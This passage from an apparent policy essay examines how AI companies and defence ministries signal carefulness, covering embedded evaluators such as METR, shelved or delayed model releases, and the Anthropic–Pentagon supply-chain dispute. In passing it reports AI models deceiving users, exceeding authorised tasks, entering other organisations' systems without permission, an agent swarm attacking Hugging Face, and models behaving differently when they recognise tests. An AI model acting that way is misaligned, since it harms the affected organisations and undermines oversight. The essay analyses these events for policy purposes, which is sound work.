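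The five measures that AI companies most often point to carry different costs, and a careless company could fake each of them in a different way:

| Measure | Main cost to a company | How a careless company could still offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Instalments, for as long as the auditors have access | Pick a friendly auditor or limit the questions |
| Published test reports | Tied hands, because later evidence may contradict them | Leave out the tests that went badly |
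| Incident reports | Immediate damage to its reputation | Report only what others would discover anyway |
| Whistleblower protection | Tied hands, because staff can expose a broken promise | Define a reportable danger very narrowly |
| Delayed release | Lost sales, which grow with the delay | Announce a delay it needed for other reasons |

Incident reports are the hardest to interpret. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. A company that reports four incidents may be less careful than one that reports none, or it may have looked harder and been more honest. If observers punish every disclosure, they give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.

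Delays can also go unnoticed. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude because it worried about starting an arms race, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast quoted by NDTV. The CSET brief counts this as a costly signal. But most people had not heard of the model at the time, so the decision could persuade them only after Anthropic disclosed it.

Whether a signal is believed also depends on the audience. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament in which both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected the members' judgments of another side's resolve. How credible members found a signal depended on their general views of foreign policy, not on their experience. The experiment concerned resolve rather than carefulness, but it suggests that the same audit could reassure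 one government and leave another suspicious.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Observers can also check whether a company kept its earlier promises. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing their models, securing them and earning public trust, and Apple joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

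The study measured how far companies had shown that they kept their promises, which is reasonable to ask of them, but it did not measure whether they kept them. A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights well and said nothing, partly because describing its defences would help a thief. A company can also score well by describing measures that work badly.

Another difficulty is that the wording of the commitments varies with when a company signed. In the July 2023 version, the commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". For the eight companies that signed in September, they covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. If a company released a model that was better than its previous best but slightly worse than a rival's, the September version would require it to test the model, while a company that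 signed in July could argue that it didn't have to.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index*, reviewers give companies letter grades for what they promise, disclose and do. The highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. A reader cannot tell from an overall grade whether a company made weak promises or broke strong ones. The institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, also chooses the criteria. Stelling and colleagues avoided mixing promises with conduct by judging only the text of the frameworks, so their scores do not measure whether companies follow them.

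None of these scores can replace a look inside the company. They are most useful for promises specific enough that an outsider can tell whether the company kept them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for making commitments verifiable and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

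On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, a separate internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that companies should police themselves.

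Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model might already have been in use inside the company for months. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders cannot assess by testing the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it carries out such evaluations, but its point about timing is sound.

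Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this information and publish their conclusions instead. Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

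A company's power to redact matters less if the evaluator can comment on the redactions. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report, assessed the scope of the redactions and the public reasons for them, and tried to mark where its own conclusions rested on private evidence. In a review of an earlier report, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm some assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers. Readers still cannot check the private evidence themselves, but they can rely on METR instead of the company that wants to sell the model.

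In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR also designed the template for Anthropic's framework, so it may be slow to notice the template's faults.

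Gyges's last objection is the most serious. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor works for the state, whereas Anthropic could expel METR. Doing so would hurt Anthropic, since journalists and the other companies would notice, and in that sense it has limited its own freedom to act. But it could also gradually make METR's access less useful, which would attract less attention.

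Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate can also make published findings harder to believe. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It and the consulting firm Accenture, with which it is working, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This will be a large sunk cost if they spend it, but a joint plan on that scale makes it harder to show that Accenture would publish a damaging finding. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

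OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

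In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, and that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. OpenAI called the programme a first phase, so broader access may follow. Altman's pledge was at least clear enough for outsiders to see that the programme fell short of it, which they could not have done if he had promised "appropriate" access.

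Critics call it safety-washing when a company advertises safety measures to look careful but changes little else. Gyges makes this kind of charge against Anthropic, writing that the plan to embed METR "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". The Federation of American Scientists viewed the frameworks more favourably, calling promises to pause a costly signal, but warned that vague thresholds let a company follow the wording of its policy while ignoring its purpose.

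The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. An observer can more easily check whether the measure lets anyone embarrass the company. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so it can correct OpenAI if the company presents a narrow inspection as a broad one. An evaluator without that right might appear to endorse conclusions it had no chance to check.

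### Two delays in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

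OpenAI gave up an imminent launch and admitted a fault in its model, and both had downsides for the company. But customers would also dislike a model that deceives them and does things they did not ask for, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. Suppose that 80 careful and 50 careless developers in the illustrative population of 200 would shelve such a model. Seeing a developer do so would raise an observer's confidence that it is careful from 50 to about 62 percent. A company would give stronger evidence of care by shelving a model that customers wanted and that failed only a safety test, such as one for whether it helps with biological weapons.

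The cost also depended on how long customers had to wait. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Rivals could conclude that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, while many published frameworks leave it unclear whether a company's tests can do so. But rivals could not tell how bad the results were or whether OpenAI had followed a fixed rule. They could have checked both if OpenAI had published the required score before the tests and the actual score afterwards.

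Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects that include alignment. It continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so this was less than a pause, but it was more than the company had seemed willing to do in June, when it indicated that it would not pause on its own (AISN, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

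Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods while pretraining is paused.

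Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things, so both could be right. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a new model even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would. A signal needs to involve a loss to the sender, but that loss can occur without making anyone much safer. However, if Anthropic's capabilities slip by only a few days, as forecast, it has probably given up less of its position in the race than six weeks would suggest.

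Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei proposed AI legislation in the same essay, but it gives rivals no reason to think the delay hurt Anthropic.

Rivals also cannot see whether Anthropic was ready to start the run in November. If chips or data were late, the company might have had to wait anyway. The staff transfers would be harder to fake, because AI companies recruit from one another and news of a sham would probably get out. METR's staff could state publicly whether the run was otherwise ready and whether security and alignment improved before it began.

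Anthropic also announced in the same essay that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six weeks if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

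A small sacrifice can also count against the company that makes it. Amodei had proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the inadequacy of Anthropic's 14 days left him nearly speechless. Anthropic called the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, but Häggström took them as a measure of how little Anthropic would give up.

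A delay that requires little sacrifice is a weaker sign of sincerity, but it is easier for rivals to copy, which helps a company that wants others to follow. Rivals are particularly likely to copy it if they think it pleased investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects recruits to reward such behaviour. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and Amodei has a stake in the theory. If the theory is right, the delay need only impress the engineers whom every company wants to hire, and rivals can follow Anthropic's example without believing in its motives.

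### Checking military practice

No defence ministry has offered outsiders anything like METR's access to Anthropic. Anyone can read the Pentagon's directive, but the senior reviews are secret, and a weapon's appearance does not show whether officials followed the procedure. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but not the software that determines whether the missile needs an operator's permission, and engineers can change that software after an inspector has left. An inspector who understood the software well enough to confirm what it does might also learn how to defeat the weapon.

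Partial checks are possible despite military secrecy. CSET suggests signaling through public commitments to test AI systems, investment in test ranges and similar facilities, and votes in international bodies. A large test range is expensive and hard to hide, so it is good evidence that a military can test its weapons, though not that it rejects those that fail. CSET also recommends that officials from rival countries discuss such signals and include them in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis. Officials might then learn which of their own assurances the other side ignores, but not whether it follows its procedures.

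Domestic inspectors can see more than outsiders. In Britain, an independent body oversees how GCHQ decides which software flaws to keep secret, and Congress receives yearly reports on American autonomous weapons. A similar body with access to secret files could report how many weapons a ministry had reviewed and whether officials had followed each step of the review. Allies might believe its reports, but a rival government would have less reason to unless the body had a record of publishing findings that embarrassed its own government.

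If the record-keeping rules in the Senate's defence bill become law, investigators looking into an accident could examine what happened even if no outsider had seen the original review. A ministry could go further and release the complete review file of a weapon it has retired, including the tests, the objections and the final decision. An independent inspector would have to choose the weapon, because the ministry would choose the one whose review went best.

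## Counting the costs of disclosure

Releasing the review file of a retired weapon would help allies trust a defence ministry, but an enemy could read the file too. Competitors can use what a company publishes, or take the customers its safety limits turn away. Courts and regulators can hold a publisher to what it wrote, which makes changing course harder. A weak early text can also lead later drafters to ask for less. A publisher has to weigh these risks against the chance that others will adopt its practice because it published.

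### What adversaries can learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Suppose state B promises not to build a weapon and state A wants to check. A must see enough to have a good chance of catching B, or B will be tempted to cheat. But inspectors who look for the forbidden weapon also see how well B defends its bases, and A could use that knowledge in an attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal is possible only if B can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating.

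For example, B might keep its promise only if A had at least a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation. If B can safely allow inspections that give A up to a 70 percent chance, they can agree on any level between those figures. If any chance above 40 percent would endanger B, no level works, even though both states would save money by not arming. In the model, the temptation to cheat cannot prevent a deal by itself, because B could allow as much inspection as A needed if inspections revealed nothing else of military value.

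Coe and Vaynman tested the theory in three settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while limits on building large warships succeeded because governments could check compliance through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they seemed fairly safe. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The three cases show that the trade-off can block agreements, but they are too few to establish how often it is the main obstacle.

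The trade-off is more severe when monitors have to look closely and when other secrets are kept nearby. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is relatively easy to check because production takes place in a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons would be much harder to check, since a state could do the work quickly at any one of many military bases. Military AI is closer to the second case because its software is easy to move and looks much like civilian software.

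Publishing a procedure avoids most of this danger. The Pentagon's directive does not reveal where a weapon is or how well it works, but it also provides much less assurance than inspections would. The trade-off becomes severe near the highest levels of disclosure, where a publisher would release individual decisions.

Publishing a procedure's operating limits requires more care than publishing the rest of it. An enemy who knew the time limit on a particular missile's attack could try to outlast it. The Pentagon reduces this risk by publishing its rule on time limits without the number of minutes. An AI company can likewise publish that it tests whether its models help with biological weapons, and who reads the results, while withholding test questions that an attacker could use as a list of problems to solve.

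Some rules are risky to publish even if they contain no numbers. If a military announced that none of its drones could fire without a live link to an operator, its enemies would know to jam the link. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) complained that advocates of nuclear transparency rarely consider whether openness might sometimes weaken deterrence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

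In 2026 Anthropic's limits on the use of its technology led to a much more expensive conflict, this time with its own government. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military use prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

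That autumn, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The two sides negotiated by email while arguing in public. Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei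 refused publicly on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The government then took four measures:

| Measure | Effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
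| Designation under an older procurement law, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law, 3 March | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | An appeals court upheld it |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures in the case before her. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if the worry was the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

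The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court gave less weight to the financial risk to one company than to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the procurement law. On 25 September, the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

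On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can buy it for unrelated work.

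The government's main argument is that a supplier that reserves a say over lawful uses could leave troops without a tool they depend on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

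The government also argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

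Anthropic replied that "lawful" was too low a standard. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

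This evidence largely answers the fear of a sudden shutdown. A presidential memorandum in June also addressed that fear by barring suppliers from disabling models without approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The evidence does less to answer the fear that Anthropic would train a future model to fail at certain tasks, because the Pentagon's own tests might miss the flaw. But any supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its product.

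### What publicity added to the cost

Anthropic's limits would have cost it money even if nobody outside the negotiations had heard of them. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Lin did not question that. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and probably some sales to defence contractors.

The government's wider measures threatened to cost Anthropic far more. It estimated that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

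The two courts disagree about whether publicity caused these measures. The district court concluded that it did. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Nobody in the government raised a possible supply chain designation until the press had reported the dispute, and the first measures came one day after Amodei publicly refused. Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. In its April order, the appeals court also said the refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

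We can't settle this from the timing, because Anthropic's public statement was also its answer to an ultimatum that expired the next day. The Pentagon's written justification is also inconclusive. Michael's memorandum lists four things that had raised the risk: Anthropic's contract terms, its wish for a role in approving uses, its conduct in the press and its questions about an operation. Only the conduct in the press concerns publicity, although Michael also complains about Anthropic's public statements elsewhere in the memorandum.

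The breadth of the measures is more revealing, because Trump's order also applied to the agency that oversees housing finance, where a refusal by Claude could hardly endanger troops. Both courts could therefore be partly right. The refusal might explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, while anger at a public challenge better explains the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. If so, the publicity accounts for most of the potential loss of billions.

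What happened to Anthropic is a poor guide to what a first publisher of a procedure should usually expect, because Anthropic was publicly criticising a powerful customer in the middle of a negotiation. It could not have kept the matter entirely private, since newspapers were quoting anonymous sources and Hegseth had announced the contract rule. Publicity also brought Anthropic support in court from 149 former judges, several technology trade associations, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

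### Competitors, courts and later drafters

When a company publishes a limit, competitors learn which business it will turn down. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The Pentagon then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). OpenAI might have won the work even if Anthropic had kept its limits from the public, since the Pentagon knew about them. Publishing a limit adds to the cost of refusing work mainly when it helps competitors find customers they would otherwise have missed. A company can reduce this cost by asking competitors to announce the same limit with it, but those with the most to gain from its refusal are the least likely to agree.

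Competitors can also save money by copying published safety work, such as Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests. A company that wants to set a norm hopes for this copying, but it becomes a drawback if the competitor spends the savings on building more capable models sooner. The company can publish the safety method and withhold any part that would also improve the product, but researchers often cannot separate the two.

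Published promises can also have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and judges can treat looser statements as evidence. The government's file on Anthropic included Amodei's January essay and the New York Times interview. The government's own statements also became evidence when Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts to find that they had meant to punish Anthropic for its views. Before publishing, an organisation can separate what it promises from what it hopes to do, and explain each limit without attacking the people it affects. Amodei did this in private emails, where he described the limits as a judgment about how Claude behaves, not about how the Pentagon runs its operations.

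Publication also makes it harder to compromise. After 26 February, Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's terms without visibly abandoning a matter of conscience. Hegseth also had less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. A publisher can easily keep some flexibility by tying a limit to evidence. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, so better test results could justify lifting that limit. It opposed domestic surveillance partly as a violation of fundamental rights, and no test of Claude would change that. Keeping more flexibility makes a promise less burdensome but less convincing.

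An early text can limit later rules if drafters treat it as settled and anyone who wants more has to justify the change. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could have had this effect since 2012, but Liang reports that the Senate committee that approved the 2027 defence bill kept the phrase and made it more demanding. According to Liang, the committee did leave out a proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and it protected Americans from surveillance less specifically than some rival bills. The old wording was a starting point for stronger rules, but it was not a dependable minimum, since Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth's January memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment.

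The House committee's bill, which leaves the details largely to the Pentagon, shows how a weak text might last. A publisher can reduce the risk that its text will hold later rules to a low standard by calling it a minimum, listing the problems it leaves unsolved, and giving examples of what its vague terms allow. If the Pentagon had said in 2012 whether a missile that cannot be called back after launch meets its standard, later drafters would have had a definite position to accept or reject.

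### Working out whether publication pays

A company can compare the gains and losses from publishing with a simple calculation. Suppose it values a norm at 100 units. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that others will adopt the practice if it stays silent and an 18 percent chance if it publishes. The expected gain from publishing is then 8 units, which is 100 multiplied by the increase of 8 percentage points. If the company loses 3 units in security, 2 in business and 2 in flexibility by publishing, the total loss is 7 units and it comes out 1 unit ahead.

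The company finds its break-even point by dividing the cost of publication by the value of the norm. With a cost of 7 units and a value of 100, publication must raise the chance of adoption by 7 percentage points, from 10 percent to 17 percent, to break even. At 16 percent the company loses 1 unit. If it valued the norm at 200 units, an increase of 3.5 points would be enough.

The benefit of publishing is only the increase it causes. A company that credited itself with the whole 18 percent would overestimate the benefit at 18 units and publish even if the costs were 15. As the satellite and software cases showed, a publisher's influence is hard to measure even years later. Nobody can forecast it to within one percentage point, so a margin of 1 unit is too small to settle the decision.

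A small chance of severe reprisal can turn the expected gain from publication into a loss. A 2 percent chance of losing 100 units, for example, lowers the expected value by 2 units and leaves the company 1 unit behind. After Anthropic's experience, a company that depends on one powerful customer would be unwise to leave this risk out, though a company with many small customers can assume a much lower chance.

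The answer also depends on who receives the benefit. A norm worth 100 units to the public might be worth only 40 to the company, which would gain 3.2 units from publishing and lose 7. The company would therefore not publish, even though the public benefit exceeds that loss. A law that makes every large developer publish reduces this problem, because a company no longer loses business to competitors that don't publish.

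### Disclosing only part

Suppose the company removes the most sensitive details. This might reduce the gain in the chance of adoption from 8 points to 6 and the costs from 7 units to 4, which would raise the net benefit from 1 unit to 2. The deleted details would have added 2 units of benefit and 3 of cost, so they were not worth publishing.

The other forms of partial disclosure can be compared in the same way. These figures are invented, and a real publisher would need to substitute its own:

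| What the publisher does | Gain | Security cost | Competition cost | Flexibility cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything now | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Publishes a redacted text | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Publishes everything after a delay | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Shares it with allies only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows it only to a trusted third party | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes a redacted text and shows the rest to a third party | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +3 |

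Redaction works best when followers do not need the deleted details. A foreign ministry can copy the order of steps in a review without seeing the test data for a particular missile. Redaction does not restore the publisher's flexibility, because its promises remain public. Removing the thresholds and leaving only headings does harm, since followers will copy the headings. If a number is too dangerous to release, the publisher can explain how it chose the number so that others can work out their own.

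Delaying publication works well for test results and individual decisions, because information about an old weapon or model gradually becomes less useful to an enemy. It works less well for the procedure itself, because other organisations may write their own policies while they wait.

Sharing information only with allies keeps it from rivals if no ally leaks it, but this cannot set a wider norm, as the American nuclear safety talks with France showed. Private sharing is more useful before publication, when allies can point out passages that reveal too much or that their own officials could not apply.

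Showing the sensitive material to a trusted third party addresses a problem that *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies in nuclear politics. A government may learn from a spy that another state is secretly building a nuclear plant. Revealing the evidence would help enforce the rules but could expose the spy. If an international organisation can keep the evidence secret and still act on it, the government can report the violation without exposing the spy.

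Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to the summary of their work, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency's inspection powers also grew after the 1991 Gulf War, so secrecy may not explain the whole fall. The arrangement also has drawbacks, because governments that supply intelligence gain some leverage and secrecy conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also warns that sharing carries risks for both the intelligence agencies and the organisations they help, but considers it critical to effective verification.

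The disclosure dilemma applies to an AI company that knows a competitor has broken a shared practice, or that wants to report an attack without showing how it detected the attacker. It does not directly apply to an organisation that publishes its own review procedure, because it has no informant to protect. Publicity may do harm even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a norm, because others learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A company that discovers one serious breach might therefore do better to tell a regulator first.

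In the invented figures, showing the redacted passages to a third party adds 2 units of benefit and 1 of cost, so it is worthwhile if the third party's fee is less than 1 unit. The benefit depends on whether the intended followers trust the third party, and the cost depends on whether the publisher can trust it to keep the passages confidential. Iraq did not trust the inspectors to keep what they saw from the United States, and a promise of confidentiality probably would not have changed that. An AI company can choose an evaluator it trusts, such as METR, but competitors may then suspect that the evaluator is too friendly. The company and its competitors could agree on an evaluator that none of them pays directly, and let it report only whether each company followed its published procedure.

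## Revising or withdrawing a published practice

An evaluator checking whether a company followed its published procedure has to know which version was in force. Anthropic issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Anyone who had copied either text, or cited it to argue for stricter rules, then had to decide whether to revise their own rules or argument.

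### What followers do when the first publisher retreats

If the first publisher weakens its practice, others may weaken theirs too. But they may keep what they adopted because they have come to value it or because their own voters and customers expect it. If a law already requires the practice, revising the published document does not remove the obligation.

Panke and Petersohn describe the first outcome in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012). One state breaks a norm, nobody punishes it, and other states conclude that they can do the same. Violations then spread from state to state, as adoption of the norm once did.

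American torture of terrorism suspects after September 2001 is a well-studied case of a powerful state turning against a norm it had supported. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) found that American policy did not affect human rights trends worldwide, but did affect the behaviour of states that had helped carry it out, especially those without strong legal protections at home. Domestic law seems to have kept some of the other partners from following the American example.

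This is awkward for a first publisher, because close partners are usually the first to adopt its practice and may also be the first to abandon it. But the partners in the torture case were taking part in a joint operation rather than imitating a published policy. Young norms also have fewer defenders, and the oldest frontier safety framework was less than three years old when Anthropic rewrote it, while the ban on torture was decades old and written into treaties.

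In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a norm can survive disputes over how it applies to a situation, and even become clearer, but that widespread disputes over whether the norm is right at all are likely to weaken it.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

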